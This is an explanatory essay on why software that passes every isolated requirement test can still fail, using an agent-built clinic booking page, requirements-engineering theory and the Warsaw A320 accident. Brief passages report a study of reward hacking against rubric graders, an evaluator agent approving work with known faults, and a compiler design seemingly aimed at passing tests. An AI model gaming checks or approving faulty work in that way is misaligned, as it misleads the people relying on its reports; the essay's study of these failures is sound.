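# When Every Requirement Passes and the Whole Deliverable Fails

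## How a deliverable can meet every requirement and still fail

A specification is a written description of what a client wants built. Engineers usually write it as a list of requirements, each narrow enough to check on its own, and the client takes delivery once every requirement has passed. A product can pass every check and still be useless, or worse than whatever it replaced. This is a known weakness that predates AI, but it has become more pressing now that clients hand whole projects to AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent often stops once the listed checks pass.

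### A booking page for a clinic

Suppose a small clinic asks an agent for a web page where patients can book appointments. Until now they have phoned the front desk. The request opens with a general sentence, "Patients should be able to book any appointment that nobody else holds, without phoning us", and then gives six requirements. The agent writes the page and a test for each requirement. Every test starts from a fresh database that holds only the few records the test adds.

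| Requirement | What its test does |
|---|---|
| List free slots | Adds three free slots, opens the page and counts three |
| Let a patient book one | Adds a free slot, books it and finds the booking in the database |
| Let a patient cancel | Adds a booking, cancels it and finds it marked "cancelled" |
| Send a confirmation | Books a slot and finds one confirmation in the outgoing mail |
| Send a reminder the day before | Adds a booking for tomorrow, runs the daily reminder job and finds one message |
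| Load each page within one second | Opens each page in turn and times it |

The page meets all six requirements, and the clinic puts it into service. On Monday a patient cancels a Thursday appointment. The slot never returns to the list, so nobody else can book it. On Wednesday the patient gets a reminder for the cancelled appointment, and on Thursday the doctor has an empty slot.

Both faults come from one missing line of code. The page keeps a table of slots, each marked free or taken, and a separate table of bookings. Booking a slot marks it as taken, but cancelling updates only the booking, so the slot stays marked as taken. The list shows only free slots, so the cancelled slot doesn't reappear, and the reminder job writes to the patient on every taken slot, so the patient who cancelled still gets a reminder. None of the six tests could have caught this, because none of them cancels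 a booking and then checks the list or runs the reminder job.

Suppose 20 patients cancel in a typical week. The receptionist used to cross out each name and offer the time to the next caller, which filled 14 of the openings. Now the receptionist works from the same page as the patients, and all 20 stay empty. The page the clinic paid for meets every requirement on its list, but cancellations leave more than three times as many appointments empty as before.

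The missing slot breaks the first requirement, since a slot that nobody holds is free on any normal reading, but the test never put the page into that state. The stray reminder doesn't break any written requirement. The clinic asked for a reminder the day before and did not add "unless the patient has cancelled", presumably because a receptionist would know this without being told.

### The terms, applied to the clinic

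Requirements engineers call "Let a patient cancel" an atomic requirement, or *clause* for short, because it states one thing and can be checked on its own. *Atomic Requirements Quick Notes* (Honig and Takada, 2016) adds that developers should be able to build and test each clause separately, and that its test should pass or fail outright.

An *acceptance criterion* is the observation that counts as a pass. For the cancellation clause, it was "the database marks the booking as cancelled". If the agent had chosen a stricter criterion, such as "the booking is marked as cancelled and the slot is back on the list", the page would have failed. The clause alone does not determine which criterion is right.

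The *goal* is the condition in the world that the client wants the system to bring about, as written down. Here, the goal is the opening sentence of the clinic's request, about booking any appointment that nobody else holds. The *purpose* is the client's reason for wanting the goal, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The clinic wants fewer empty appointments but didn't say so in its request. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), makes a related distinction between needs, which describe what people want to do with a system, and requirements, which describe what the system must do to meet those needs. It recommends asking "for what purpose?" of a requirement, mainly to catch requirements that dictate a design. The question is also useful for the clinic's list. For "let a patient cancel", the obvious answer is that somebody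 else can then have the time, but the page prevents that.

*Verification* means checking that a deliverable meets its stated requirements. The standard definition, which SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* reproduces from an online reference work for systems engineers, requires objective evidence that the system fulfils them. NASA's handbook, as quoted in Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing*, requires proof that a product can meet each "shall" statement, where "shall" marks a formal requirement. The clinic's six tests are verification in this sense.

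*Validation* means checking that the deliverable does what its users need in its real setting. IEEE's *System Validation* states the guiding question as whether we are building the right system. For the clinic, validation would mean observing the page in use over some ordinary days with real patients, including a few who change their minds.

An *isolated test* checks one clause or feature by itself, as all six of the agent's tests do. In a *holistic acceptance test*, the client tries or judges the whole deliverable in use to decide whether to accept it. The clinic could have run one by asking the receptionist to use the page alongside the old diary for a week, and paying only if the diary came out at least as full. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* includes user acceptance tests and demonstrations of realistic scenarios in validation.

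These distinctions are not new, and the standard texts already warn against treating a full set of passes as success. Both IEEE pages say that a system can pass every verification check and still fail its users. INCOSE makes acceptance of a system depend on validation, and notes that every requirement in a set can be correct while the set is incomplete. In these warnings, the fault lies mostly in requirements that are wrong, incomplete or misunderstood. That explanation fits the stray reminder well but the missing slot less well, because "list free slots" was a good requirement and the page did not meet it after a cancellation.

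### Delegating the work to an agent

Handing a job to an agent works much the same way in different tools. The client writes a request and the criteria a finished result must meet. The agent produces a version, and a checker compares it with the criteria. If it fails any, the agent receives a list of the failures and tries again. The client gets the files when everything passes or the attempts run out.

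Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a documentation page for the company's hosted agents, describes one such loop in detail. Its example is a spreadsheet valuing the retailer Costco from projected cash flows. The client sends a description of the job and a rubric listing the criteria for grading it. A separate grader scores each criterion independently. It has its own context window (the text a model has before it) so that the first agent's choices do not influence it. The agent gets three rounds by default and 20 at most. Once the grader finds that the work meets the rubric, it returns the result "satisfied" and the session goes idle. The sample explanation on the page begins "All 12 criteria met".

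The same documentation recommends that clients use a criterion like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" instead of "The data looks good." This is sensible advice, since vague criteria produce erratic grades, but only the vague criterion in this example covers the data as a whole.

Other toolmakers have built similar loops. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a component that keeps an agent revising until every criterion passes or it reaches a cap. LangChain compares this to the "/goal" command in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Such loops can also be used for work other than code. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) applies the loop to a research brief, with a grader that opens every link and checks every quotation. The paper starts from the observation that agents are good at producing work that looks done.

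Some loops check much more than isolated features. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described one in which a building agent and an evaluating agent agree in writing on what "done" means before each stage of work. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would, and a score below the threshold on any criterion fails the stage. In one project, a program for making video games, a single stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. Rajasekaran also gave the same one-sentence request for that program to a single agent working alone. The result looked right at first and its characters appeared on the screen, but they did not respond to the controls because the connection between the character definitions and the running game was broken. The full loop produced a playable version, but the evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because in early runs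 it found real faults, rated them as minor and approved the work anyway.

### Why the checks often decide what gets built

Two versions of the booking page could both pass all six tests even though only one frees the slot when a patient cancels. The tests don't distinguish them, so the loop stops at whichever the agent writes first. This can happen without the agent cheating or cutting corners, because the agent receives feedback only about failures that a check can detect. A fault outside every check can persist through any number of attempts.

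Someone who reads or uses the whole deliverable can still catch a failure that the requirements miss. This is harder in large projects, where *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight is reduced to the automated tests. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months, including the tests. People on the team may review a change but do not have to. They still turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes, and hundreds of colleagues used the product during those months, so the whole product got plenty of use beyond the tests. A client without that many users has much less to rely on besides the tests.

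The best-documented case of checks guiding a large build may be the 100,000-line C compiler that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write in early 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of the effort went into tests and other feedback for the agents, and concludes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Carlini also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

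Outside experts who examined the result partly disagreed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, drew attention to a review that Modular published by Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language. Lattner judged that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite. Regehr tested the same compiler with randomly generated programs. After 11 bug fixes, two overnight runs of about 200,000 tests each found no program that it translated wrongly. The original tests had missed those 11 bugs, which supports Lattner, but the bugs were few and evidently fixable. Random testing of this kind checks only whether the translation is correct, so it reveals little about whether the design is sound or the compiler is pleasant to use.

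Many code changes written by agents go unreviewed, but much of this seems to come from the kind of project rather than the kind of author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) on the hosting site GitHub. About 61% received no review, and the paper's counts imply that only about 16% had any human reviewer. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, the same counts imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones.

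In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that, among changes that projects had accepted, the share of agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined the agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 22% for human-written changes. They caution that studies disagree on whether oversight is growing or shrinking. People may work harder when they review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

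Checks therefore decide what gets built only where nobody examines what they leave out, and I would not assume that this describes most professional software teams. It does describe the clinic, because its staff cannot read code. Even code review would not fully solve the problem. A programmer who read only the cancellation code would see a short, tidy function that marks a booking as cancelled, as the clause requires.

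### The inference

Behind the clinic's decision to put the page into service lies a short piece of reasoning:

1. Every clause in the specification passes its test.
2. Therefore the deliverable is acceptable.

Organizations treat a deliverable as a success whenever they pay for it, release it or call it "satisfied" because every requirement passed. Few engineers would defend the logic of inferring that the whole works because each requirement is met.

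The more useful sense of "acceptable" is that the client, knowing how the deliverable behaves in use, would have good reason to take it, given the goal and the purpose. In this sense, a deliverable can meet every requirement and still be unacceptable. A contractor might instead define "acceptable" as "meets what the client signed for". That definition makes the step from meeting the requirements to being acceptable close to trivial, and it may well settle who owes whom money, but it doesn't help the clinic decide whether to keep using the page.

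A more modest defence, and a fair one, treats the passes as evidence of success instead of proof. A page that failed the booking test would certainly be no good, and for a small, familiar kind of job, a full set of passes may make success likely. How likely depends on the argument's unstated premises about what the tests show, whether the requirements are compatible, and whether together they describe what the client wanted.

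All six tests passed and the clinic has more empty appointments, and both facts follow from the same missing line of code. People sometimes loosely call this a paradox because the two facts sound incompatible. A paradox in the strict sense draws a contradiction, or something just as hard to accept, from premises that all seem true, and there is no contradiction here. The clinic's experience shows that passing every test doesn't rule out failure, so at least one of the premises behind the assumption that it does must be false.

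## Why specifications are split into single requirements

The clinic's page failed because of how cancelling and listing interact, which no test covered. Engineers still have good reasons to split a specification into single requirements rather than ask for a working booking page and judge the result as a whole. Several of those reasons are stronger when an agent does the work.

### One requirement, one sentence

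INCOSE calls a requirement *singular* when it states one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor. It should be a single sentence with one main verb, and words such as "and", "unless" and "but" are a sign that the sentence may contain two requirements. In one of INCOSE's examples, a fire system must open the security entrances and unlock the fire doors when it detects a fire. INCOSE splits this into two requirements and repeats the fire condition in each.

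Engineers *allocate* each requirement to the part of the system that has to meet it, and different teams may build the entrances and the fire doors. They also *trace* each requirement by recording the need it came from and the tests that check it. Both jobs are awkward when one sentence holds two things with different owners or sources. A combined requirement is also harder to verify. If the entrances open and the fire doors stay locked, it has half passed, and its status gives little idea of what to fix. INCOSE therefore counts a requirement that is not singular as neither verifiable nor correct.

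How small a requirement should be is partly a matter of judgment. *Lack of Attention to Singular (or Atomic) Requirements* (Honig, Noda and Takada, 2016) defines an atomic requirement as a complete description of one function, feature, need or capability, with all its details and limits. Its example, logging in, includes checking the password, storing passwords in encrypted form, locking the account after a third failed attempt and closing the screen after a timeout. INCOSE would presumably split this into at least four requirements. Honig and colleagues keep them together because they describe a single interaction between the user and the system. They also expect managers to benefit by counting requirements to gauge a project's size, tying payments to individual requirements, and dropping whole ones when the project runs late. They acknowledge that much of this is conjecture, and they found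 little earlier work on what makes a requirement single.

Volere, a method for gathering requirements, records more context with each one. *Atomic Requirements* (Robertson and Robertson, 2009), by Volere's creators, calls a requirement atomic when it is measurable, testable, traceable and detailed enough to need no further breakdown. Each requirement gets a card with a rationale, a list of conflicting requirements and a "fit criterion", the measurement that decides whether a solution meets it. In the paper's library example, the product must identify all outstanding books on loan to a borrower. Without the card, this could mean every book the borrower still has. The fit criterion narrows it to loans whose expiry date has arrived or passed, and the rationale explains that librarians need to see overdue loans when deciding whether to extend a loan.

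The Robertsons add that the collection of atomic requirements specifies everything the solution has to do. If that were always true, a deliverable that met every requirement would need no further check. This claim is much stronger than the ones about allocation, tracing and testing, and those benefits don't depend on it.

### What splitting does for delegated work

When one criterion contains several requirements, an agent can satisfy a careless grader by meeting only some of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. A second model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers counted a credit as wrong when a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected it. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 32.9% went to answers that met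 one part of a criterion but missed another. A better grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the proportions of each kind barely changed. Splitting those criteria would make the grader judge the missing part separately, though most of the wrong credits came from errors that splitting would not prevent.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine ways a grading rubric can fail, drawn from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. One is being "non-atomic", which means bundling several requirements into a single criterion. Their bad example awards ten points to a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". Two graders could reasonably disagree about how to score an accurate but dull summary.

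Aich and colleagues also took 60 rubrics written by experts and merged some of the criteria. The merged versions scored much higher on average relevance to the task (an effect size of 1.5) because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Anyone who selects rubrics by average relevance will tend to pick bundled ones. This experiment measured the rubrics, not the grades they produce, so it is better evidence of why bundling is tempting than of how much harm it does.

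Splitting can also reward half-done work. If the score is an average over criteria, an agent that meets half of them earns half the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which describes a way of training models on atomic criteria, openly accepts this trade-off because partial credit gives the model something to learn from when an answer meets only some criteria. A delivery loop that keeps going until every criterion passes, like Anthropic's, does not have this problem.

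Single requirements also make faults easier to find. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) make this argument about benchmarks for coding agents. A test run on one large task can take hours and yields little information. If it fails, the developers know that something in the agent's setup went wrong, perhaps its instructions, its tools or the checks on its work, but they may have to change components one at a time to find out which. The argument concerns the parts of an agent system, not the clauses of a specification, but a client who rejects a whole deliverable without saying why leaves the agent in a similar position. Gorinova and colleagues want to keep end-to-end scores, which they agree reflect real use, alongside tests of components, just as software teams test small pieces both separately and together.

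A failed clause locates a fault only roughly. If the clinic had checked the list after a cancellation, the "list free slots" clause would have failed, although the missing line belonged in the code for cancelling. Even so, an agent told that a cancelled slot is missing from the list has far less to search than one told only that the clinic is unhappy.

The best evidence for splitting concerns this kind of feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten items, and let them revise their answers over five turns. Most models barely improved when they had to find the faults themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, gained 1.8 points. When told which items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. The same checklist supplied both the feedback and the final score,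 so the gain shows that models can fix failures they are told about, but not whether their answers improved in other ways.

More recent models show a similar gap. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), agents worked through 64 tasks without knowing all the requirements and received a user's observations after each submission. By the next submission, the leading models had fixed between 37.0% and 58.7% of the requirements the user had brought up, but at most 17.6% of the remaining requirements that nobody had mentioned.

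The observations described the consequences of breaking the specification's rules, and the most common failure was to repair the consequence without meeting the rule. For example, the clinic's receptionist might report that Thursday's ten o'clock slot is missing, and an agent could restore that slot without changing how cancelling works. Two submissions after the report, 40% of the reported requirements remained unmet, although the same models met 84% of those when they had the full specification. This is a good reason to write the rule down as a clause instead of waiting for users to complain.

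Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, studied teams of agents that built ten web applications from scratch in up to three rounds. After each round, an automated grader listed the unmet requirements with its evidence for each. Scores rose from one round to the next in 82.0% of cases. Ren and colleagues argue that such feedback works better than a single overall score. However, their figures compare successive rounds rather than different kinds of feedback, so some of the gain may come from having another attempt.

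Most of the failures they catalogued were half-finished features. About 86% of the unmet items had received partial credit. In one typical case, an account-deletion function ended the user's session but left their messages in place. This closely resembles the clinic's cancellation fault.

The grader also recorded which requirements depended on others, since a broken login can make everything behind it untestable. In one run, the grader skipped 14 later checks because one prerequisite was broken. The system used these dependencies to put root causes ahead of symptoms in the agents' repair list. Repairs could still break other features. In another run, the third round fixed profile editing and some documentation but broke user search, message sending and several group functions, and the score fell from 80.9 to 66.0.

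### Actions that belong together

INCOSE applies its rule flexibly. It notes that some organizations allow a single requirement that someone extinguish a lit match and dispose of it in a container, because nobody should ever do one without the other. If the requirement were split, a tester could put out one match on a table, drop another into the container while it was still burning, and record two passes. INCOSE suggests joining the actions with a capitalized AND, so that the requirement is met only when both are done. The AND doesn't specify the order, so a match that burned out in the container would arguably still pass.

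Other exceptions in the guide follow similar reasoning. When a device switches on, its supply voltage has a magnitude, a rise time, an overshoot and a settling time. INCOSE would let one requirement refer to a drawing that shows all four, because they describe a single action, but it accepts that some organizations will prefer four requirements. In another example, two valves must close within five seconds of the temperature passing 95 °C and within two seconds of each other. Testing one valve alone cannot establish that the second condition is met.

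INCOSE's test for these cases is whether the actions will always be allocated, traced and verified together. By that test, the clinic could have written "cancel the booking AND release the slot" as one requirement, since a cancellation that leaves the slot taken is of little use. The risk, which Mahmoud and colleagues measured, is that a grader sees the first half and passes the whole requirement. A combined clause is therefore safe only if its acceptance criterion checks both halves in the same run. Two separate clauses also need that check, but it is easier to overlook when each has its own test.

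### What a set needs beyond its members

INCOSE gives six characteristics that a set of requirements must have, in addition to those it expects of each requirement.

| Characteristic | What it means for the set |
|---|---|
| Complete | It covers everything necessary, including behaviour under abnormal conditions |
| Consistent | Its members do not conflict or overlap, and they use the same terms and units |
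| Feasible | The project can achieve all of it within its cost, schedule and technology, at acceptable risk |
| Comprehensible | Readers can tell what the system must do and how it relates to the larger system around it |
| Able to be validated | Someone can show that meeting the requirements will meet the needs behind them |
| Correct | It accurately represents those needs |

The clinic's list was incomplete because it had no rule about reminders for cancelled appointments. INCOSE warns that a first analysis tends to focus on desired behaviour under expected conditions, and recommends also analysing what happens when events go differently. Cancellations are common, and asking "what if the patient cancels?" at each line of the list would have revealed the reminder problem.

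Feasibility gets the guide's clearest example of a set that may fail although each member is fine. It lists ten requirements for a laptop:

- It weighs less than 0.9 kg.
- It has 1 terabyte of storage.
- It has 4 gigabytes of memory.
- It has a wireless network interface.
- It has an Ethernet port.
- It has two USB-C ports.
- It has an HDMI port.
- It survives a drop from one metre.
- It survives temperatures of ±50 °C.
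- It retails for less than $900.

Each of the ten requirements looks achievable, even to a non-expert. INCOSE argues that nobody can be as sure of meeting all ten at once, because human intuition becomes unreliable beyond a couple of dimensions.

Suppose a basic laptop weighs 700 grams. Protection against the drop adds 100 grams, a battery that survives the cold adds 80, and the full-size ports add 70. The laptop stays under the 900-gram limit with any one or two of these additions, since the heaviest pair brings it to 880 grams, but all three bring it to 950. An engineer who checked the requirements one or even two at a time would find nothing wrong. The price limit creates the same difficulty, because lighter materials usually cost more.

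With a laptop, such a conflict tends to surface eventually, because testers weigh and drop the same machine. The clinic's page passed six tests, but each started from a fresh database, so the page never had to pass all six in one continuous state.

INCOSE recommends models and prototypes for judging feasibility, and compares the set of requirements to a bucket whose size depends on cost, schedule and technology. It acknowledges that wording alone often does not reveal a conflict, and asks engineers to link requirements that depend on each other so that when one changes, they review the others. INCOSE also wants each requirement to make sense without reference to any other, so these links have to be recorded outside the text of the requirements. If a client pastes only that text into an agent's instructions, the agent does not receive the links.

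### Singular, local and tested alone

Much of the suspicion of single requirements comes from treating three properties as one. A requirement can be singular, it can be *local* (only one part of the system determines whether it holds), and it can have an isolated test. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

INCOSE gives the example of an ambulance control system that must communicate the details of an incident to the driver while maintaining communication with the caller. INCOSE accepts this as a single requirement because it has one main verb and the rest of the sentence qualifies that verb. But a tester who tried the link to the driver with no caller on the line would not have tested the full requirement.

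The clinic could have written a clause of the same kind:

> When a patient cancels a booking, the page shall list the slot as free to other patients within one minute.

This requirement is singular by INCOSE's standard, with a condition, one action and a measurable limit. It also describes end-to-end behaviour, because it depends on the cancellation code, the table of slots and the list. To test it, the agent would have to add a slot, book it as one patient, cancel the booking, and open the list as another patient. The delivered page would fail this test.

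| Clause | Singular? | Local? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a patient cancel | Yes | Yes, as the agent read it | Isolated: cancel a booking that the test added |
| List free slots | Yes | No, because booking and cancelling change which slots are free | Isolated: count three new slots |
| Show each slot's date and the doctor's name | No | Yes | Isolated: open the list and read one entry |
| List a cancelled slot as free | Yes | No | Book, cancel and list in one run |

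The clinic's mistake is in the row for "list free slots". The clause correctly stated a single requirement, but meeting it depended on several parts of the page, and the agent tested it as if it depended on only one. A stricter test of that clause would have been enough, but the longer clause spells out the sequence, so an agent that writes one test per clause has to test the sequence too.

When engineers allocate work, they often divide a singular clause into clauses that each cover only one part of the system. An engineer dividing the new clause between two programmers might write that cancelling shall mark the slot as free, and that the list shall show every slot marked as free. Each programmer can then build and test one clause alone. INCOSE asks that such smaller requirements together be sufficient to achieve the intent of the original. These two appear to be sufficient, as long as both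 programmers use the same mark in the same table. Only the original clause's test would reveal a mismatch, so the engineer should keep that clause and its test after dividing the work.

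## The conditions under which clauses add up to the goal

An engineer who divides a clause between two programmers has to ask whether the parts are still enough for the original. The same question applies to the clinic's whole list and the goal at the top of its request. "Every clause passes, therefore the deliverable is acceptable" is invalid as it stands, but five premises make it valid:

1. Each pass verdict is correct, so the clause really held under the conditions of its test.
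2. The clauses hold jointly in the delivered system during real use.
3. The clauses and the domain assumptions together entail the goal.
4. The domain assumptions are true.
5. The written goal is what the client needs.

A *domain assumption* is a statement about the surroundings of a system that must be true if meeting the clauses is to achieve the goal. The clinic made one when it took for granted that its patients can use a web page. If C1 to Cn are the clauses, D is all the domain assumptions together and G is the goal, the third premise is:

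> C1 ∧ … ∧ Cn ∧ D ⊨ G

The sign ∧ means "and". The sign ⊨ means "entails", so G is true in every possible situation where everything on the left is true.

If all five premises hold, the clauses are true of the page in use and the assumptions are true of the clinic. Everything on the left of the formula is then true there, so the goal is true too. Since the goal is what the client needs, the client has good reason to accept the page. So if a deliverable passes every check and is still useless, at least one premise must be false.

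In the fifth premise, "what the client needs" would have to include privacy and everything else the clinic cares about, because a page that lets patients book any open appointment but also publishes their names still achieves the clinic's written goal. The stray reminder is a milder example, since it annoys a patient but doesn't stop anyone from booking.

The conclusion follows from the other four premises without the first. The first is on the list because the verdicts are usually the only evidence that the clauses hold in use. A mistaken pass does no harm if the clause is true anyway, and correct verdicts aren't enough, as the clinic's test of "list free slots" showed.

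### Where the formula comes from

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out this way of relating clauses to goals in the 1990s. Their terms can be confusing because they use "requirement" for what the client wants to be true in the world, which this report calls the goal, and "specification" for what the clauses describe. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises the definitions in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. A requirement states what the customer wants. A specification also describes something desired, but programmers can implement it directly. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption, describes what is true of the surroundings with or without the machine.

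In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) illustrates the relationship with a lift. The customer wants the lift to stop at the right floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors. Facts about the equipment connect the two. The sensor at a floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor stops. If the software switches the motor off as soon as the sensor turns on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lengthens the stopping distance to 12 inches, the software still meets its specification, but passengers face a step of nearly 4 inches.

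Jackson writes the relationship as E, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement R can be derived from E, a description of the environment, and S, the specification. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relationship to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Zave says the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

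Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not merely an "if … then" statement. "If the page meets the list, patients can book any open appointment" might be true of one clinic, but it would be another claim about the world that someone would have to check. An entailment must hold without any further knowledge of the environment. If a reviewer needs an extra fact to get from the clauses to the goal, that fact is an unwritten domain assumption.

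### Refining the clinic's goal

Axel van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* describes KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a method that works from the goal down to the clauses. An analyst asks how the system could achieve the goal, replaces it with subgoals, and repeats this for each subgoal until every one can be assigned to a single person, device or program. Subgoals assigned to the software become its requirements. Those assigned to people or other equipment are "expectations", which the software cannot enforce, so they count as domain assumptions here.

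A set of subgoals correctly refines its parent when it meets three conditions:

- **Sufficient.** The subgoals and the known facts about the domain entail the parent. Van Lamsweerde calls this completeness.
- **Consistent.** The subgoals and those facts don't contradict each other. Without this condition a contradictory set would count as sufficient, since a contradiction entails anything.
- **Minimal.** If the analyst removes any subgoal, the rest no longer entail the parent.

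The clinic's goal, stated more exactly, is that patients can book any future appointment slot that nobody holds without phoning. For that, the page has to list every such slot, a patient who picks a listed slot has to get it, and patients have to be able to use the page.

The page can't directly check who holds a slot, because that is settled between the patient and the clinic and the software has only its own table. So the subgoal about listing splits again into two: the page lists every slot marked free, and every slot that nobody holds is marked free. Van Lamsweerde calls the second kind an accuracy goal, because it ties what the software can read to what the client cares about.

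A slot may have no holder either because no patient has ever booked it or because its last holder has given it up. Covering both cases produces the rest of the refinement.

| Statement | Who makes it true | On the clinic's list? |
|---|---|---|
| The page lists every slot marked free | The page | Yes |
| A patient who picks a listed slot gets it | The page | Yes |
| A new slot starts out marked free | The page | Not stated, but the page does it |
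| Only a booking marks a slot as taken | The page | Not stated, but the page does it |
| A cancellation marks the slot free again | The page | No |
| Patients can reach the page and use it | Patients | No, the clinic assumed it |
| Anyone who gives up an appointment cancels it on the page | Patients and the receptionist | No, the clinic assumed it |

To check that the rows are sufficient, take any future slot that nobody holds. If no patient has ever booked it, it is still marked free, as it was at the start. If its last holder gave it up, they cancelled on the page, which marked it free again. Either way the page lists it, and a patient who wants it can find it, pick it and get it. The argument uses every row. The rows are also consistent, since all of them could be true at once on an ordinary day at the clinic.

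The row about cancellations corresponds to the line missing from the code. If "free" in "list free slots" has its ordinary meaning, the clauses already cover cancellations. But if it means "marked free in the table", as the agent in effect took it, the page satisfies every clause and the clauses don't entail the goal. With the refinement, somebody has to choose between the two readings before the agent starts work.

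### Finding a missing clause

The direct way to test a refinement is to look for a counterexample, a possible sequence of events where every subgoal and assumption is true but the parent goal is false. The clinic's original list has a counterexample if "free" is read narrowly. A patient books a slot and cancels it, then another patient looks for that slot and can't find it.

Van Lamsweerde describes software that automates this search, using the example of a railway track divided into blocks. The parent goal is that a train on one block eventually reaches the next. An analyst proposes two subgoals: the signal eventually changes to "go", and a train moves to the next block when its signal shows "go". The program looks for a history that satisfies both subgoals but violates the parent, and finds one in which the train goes back to the previous block. The analyst needs a third subgoal, that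 the train waits on its block until the signal changes. Most people would assume this without noticing, much as the clinic assumed that a cancelled slot would reopen.

This search covers only particular trains and blocks, over histories up to a length the analyst chooses, so it can find a gap but cannot rule one out. KAOS also has a catalogue of refinement patterns that researchers have already proved correct. An analyst can find the same gap without any search by matching the two railway subgoals against the pattern for splitting a goal into cases. Completing the pattern proves that the refinement is sufficient.

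Even a proof shows only that requirements are complete relative to the goals someone has written down. Van Lamsweerde defines a set of requirements as complete if, together with the expectations and domain properties, it entails every *identified* goal. Suppose an engineer adds the clause "booking a slot marks it as taken" to the clinic's requirements. The argument above doesn't need it, because the goal concerns only slots that nobody holds, so the clause is surplus under the minimality condition. But without it the page would keep listing booked slots, and two patients could turn up for the same appointment.

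The clause serves a different goal, which the clinic never wrote down, that no two patients hold the same slot. Van Lamsweerde calls a requirement *pertinent* if the argument for some identified goal uses it. The clinic's clauses about confirmations and reminders aren't pertinent to its one written goal either. A clause like this may be unnecessary, or it may serve a goal that somebody forgot to write down, and asking the client why it is there usually settles which. But this check can't reveal a missing goal if the clinic hasn't written any clause that serves it.

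### A false assumption at Warsaw

A refinement can be sufficient, consistent and minimal and still depend on something untrue. The stock example in this literature is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway while landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, an excerpt from a software engineering textbook, sums it up as "The software worked, but the system failed." Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the fault may lie in an assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That is false when a plane aquaplanes, because its tyres can slide on a film of water without turning.

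The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a different condition for each of the three braking devices.

| Device | When it can operate |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
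| Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the plane | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their main mode | The wheels on both are turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed |

The software relied on compressed shock absorbers, not wheel rotation, to determine that the plane had landed before allowing reverse thrust. This check was justified because reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic, as O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements* explains.

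The crew had heard warnings of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the plane's weight, and the flight recorder did not register the left gear on the ground until 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then began to deploy, and the wheel brakes took effect about 4 seconds after that. The plane left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

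The case fits the entailment formula well. One way to state the goal is that the crew can use reverse thrust if and only if the plane is on the runway. The clause is that the reversers deploy, when selected, if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed. The assumption is that both are compressed if and only if the plane is on the runway. Together they entail the goal. The software met the clause, but half the assumption was false, because the plane rolled along the runway on one main gear for 9 seconds.

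Wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, but only if the wheels on both sides spun up, and the left ones had little or no contact with the runway. The Main Commission also thinks the plane was probably aquaplaning from the start of its roll. According to an analysis hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the tyres on the runway never reached the required speed. The textbook assumption about turning wheels was therefore false that day, but this only partly explains the delay.

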